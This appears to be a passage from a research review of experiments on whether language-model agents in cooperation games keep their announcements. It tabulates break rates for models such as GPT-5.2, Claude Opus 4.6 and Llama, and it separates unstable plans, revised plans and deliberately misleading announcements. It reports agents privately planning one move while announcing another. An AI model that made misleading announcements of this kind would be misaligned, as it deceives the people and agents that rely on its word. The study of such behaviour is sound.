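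The control doesn't rule out another explanation. The test pools both players' decisions. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent may tend to send fives and the cooperative agent threes. The threes would then go to a player that was going to defect anyway, and the fives to one that was going to cooperate. This would create a dependence between messages and moves even if neither player read the messages, unless the shuffling kept the two players' messages apart. Buscemi and colleagues don't say that it did. Numbers from a generator couldn't reveal this problem, because they don't vary with the sender's personality.

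The experiment measured cooperation and the receiver's response, not whether senders did what they announced, and a sender can't keep or break an announcement made of numbers with no agreed meaning. A partner could still learn to predict moves from the numbers if the two were related, but in the following games the numbers were of little help, despite their obvious structure. In 18 of 50 one-shot Stag Hunts between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten fours (the payoff for hunting stag together) and the selfish agent sent ten threes (the payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag). After this identical exchange, the cooperative agent hunted stag nine times and hare nine times. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent received the start of the Fibonacci sequence, continued it in its reply, and then defected.

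### Promises in words

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on announcements with a plain meaning. They used six one-shot games for three to five players. In three of them, players choose between two actions:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, they split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In El Farol, each decides whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go.
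- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone must accept a cost or everyone suffers a larger one.

In the other three, players choose a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to give to a common pool, or how much effort to put into a project whose success is limited by the member who puts in the least.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements assigned to them. The experimenters worked through every possible set of announcements and told the model which one it had supposedly made. A model that ignored its assigned announcement would break it half the time with two options and five times out of six with six options, or about 67% overall if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%, and seven of the other models broke between 54% and 68.2%. Only Qwen3-30B, which broke 29.4%, seems to have been influenced much by its assigned announcement.

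The models broke their announcements less often when doing so would harm the group. They did so in 38.4% of cases where they would gain at the group's expense, compared with 72.9% where they could gain without harming it.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers then let models write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of each of the six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, and chose its move after seeing everyone's announcements. The table covers groups of five identical agents, with 1,000 decisions in each cell. The first figure is the percentage of announcements that an agent broke when its private plan already differed from the announcement. The second is the percentage it broke even though the announcement matched its plan.

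| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.6 / 0.1 | 26.2 / 0.5 | 98.2 / 0.2 |
| El Farol | 15.9 / 33.4 | 27.0 / 9.6 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Shared lake | 40.2 / 34.0 | 48.0 / 5.8 | 2.8 / 7.3 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1.3 / 27.9 | 27.5 / 34.4 | 57.2 / 8.5 |
| Common pool | 23.5 / 2.0 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 82.9 / 4.7 |
| Group project | 11.6 / 3.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.8 / 6.2 |

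No model was honest or dishonest across the board. Llama's total rate ran from 10.1% at the lake to 98.6% in El Farol. (The paper's statement that "the same model" ranged from 0% to 98.6% combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.)

Results from the Diner's Dilemma show that the rate at which agents break their announcements reveals little about their behavior by itself. Ordering the expensive dish always gives an agent 3.8 points more than ordering the cheap one, but everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT agents earned exactly 2 points in every round, so they must always have ordered the expensive dish. Because their order never varied, their announcements could not help predict it. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but in the opposite direction. They announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one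 and earned 2.99 points on average. They gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5, even though almost all of them were cooperating.

Agents can also become more honest in their announcements without behaving any better. In this game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as the announcements became accurate, but every agent still earned 2 points.

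Believing other agents' announcements could lower an agent's score. A single Llama agent tended to order cheaply when others announced that they would. Announcing first among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 points a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Its losses were larger when it announced last and so heard more promises before making its own. But two Llama agents among three GPT agents came out 2.85 points ahead, which Shi and colleagues don't explain.

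### Three causes of mismatch

An agent can make a different move from the one it announced because it had no stable plan when it wrote the announcement, because it revised its plan afterwards, or because it chose the announcement to mislead. A record of announcements and moves looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know the plan at the time of the announcement and what the agent would do if it had to decide again.

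| Cause | Plan at the time of the announcement | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| No stable plan | None, or a weak leaning | The move varies when the agent decides again from the same information |
| Revised plan | Matches the announcement | The move changes when new information arrives, but not without it |
| Misleading announcement | Contradicts the announcement | The move follows the earlier plan |

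A model that reasons in text may not have a stable plan. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked how likely a model was to choose each of four actions as its reasoning progressed. At the start, the action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The model typically settled on that action about halfway through its reasoning. Even after the action's probability had passed 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that another action would later become more likely. A model that announced its action before this reasoning would therefore often do so before it had a plan.

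However, an agent that often changes its move may still have a plan. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move between rounds 94.4% of the time. An agent choosing at random with fixed odds would change at most half the time on average. Qwen was mostly alternating between its two moves, so a partner could have predicted its moves from the round number.

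The private plans in *When Agents Lie* separate misleading announcements from the other two causes of broken announcements, revised plans and unstable plans. Planned breaks outnumbered unplanned ones in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements. The unplanned breaks look largely like revisions. In the Diner's Dilemma and the common pool, one action is best whatever the others do, so an agent has no reason to reconsider after hearing their announcements, and at most 4.7% of announcements were broken without a plan to do so. In El Farol, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the lake, the best move depends on the other players, and up to 34.4% were broken this way. Some of these breaks could still come from unstable plans, because each agent made its final decision only once. Repeating that decision with and without the others' announcements would distinguish revisions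 from unstable plans.

The plans are weaker evidence of an intention to mislead than they appear. They are self-reports, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. In the prompt, Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their outcome, promised that the plan would stay private, and asked separately what they would do and what they would say. This may have suggested that the two should differ. The agents also saw their plan again just before choosing a move, which probably made them more likely to follow it.

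The plans also showed that agents sometimes kept announcements they had planned to break. In 22% of its decisions in El Farol, Claude planned a different move from the one it announced, but then made the announced move. These decisions accounted for about a third of the announcements it kept. A comparison of only announcements and moves would have counted them as honest.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* can't distinguish the causes, since the models had no part in writing the announcements. It did use GPT-5.1 to judge the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise in most cases. This is weak evidence about what the models had noticed, because they had been asked for only brief reasoning.

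### Tested remedies

Designers could have an agent choose its action before it writes its message, as Cicero did. *When Agents Lie* used this order, and agents still broke up to 98.6% of their announcements. Choosing first gives an agent a definite action to report but no reason to report it truthfully. It also takes an extra call to the model each round.

Concern for reputation might give agents a reason to do what they announce. After every round in that experiment, each agent rated the others' trustworthiness, and it saw the ratings it had given before planning the next round. In the common pool, GPT broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. But Llama kept breaking about 90%, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma GPT's share rose from 10% to 33%. The experiment had no comparison group without ratings, so GPT's drop in the common pool could instead come from experience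 with the payoffs. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work.

Sending messages can make an agent's behaviour steadier. Lorè and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Messages cut the average rate of move changes from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised payoffs. Most of the effect came from Qwen and Granite, the two models that had been alternating moves. Of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. Steadiness doesn't show that agents are honest, because an agent that announces cooperation and defects in every round is also steady.

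More explicit instructions helped with a related problem in Wang's poker experiment. Claude Haiku often stated a correct rule for when to raise, but then didn't raise because the hand looked weak. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. An agent instructed this way gives up its own judgement, which matters if the rule is wrong, and Wang's rule simplified good poker. The instruction also addresses mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its decisions, not broken promises to someone else.

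None of these experiments trained a model to do what it announced. The closest evidence comes from Foutter and colleagues, who rewarded driving models for consistency. The reward made the models more consistent but slightly less accurate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own traits predicted their behaviour poorly. It argued that training should target behaviour directly, but did not test this.

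Software could force an agent to do whatever it announced, but the agent could then no longer respond to the others' announcements. An agent that had announced the cheap dish would have to order it even after the other four had announced expensive ones, and would get −1.8 points instead of 2. If three of five agents announced that they were going to El Farol, all three would have to go and lose 5 points each, though any of them could have stayed at home for 0. An agent that could send a correction, as the forerunner of S# did when it changed its plan, could still react and warn its partners. In both of Shi's experiments, the agents could not send a correction between their final decision and the payoff.
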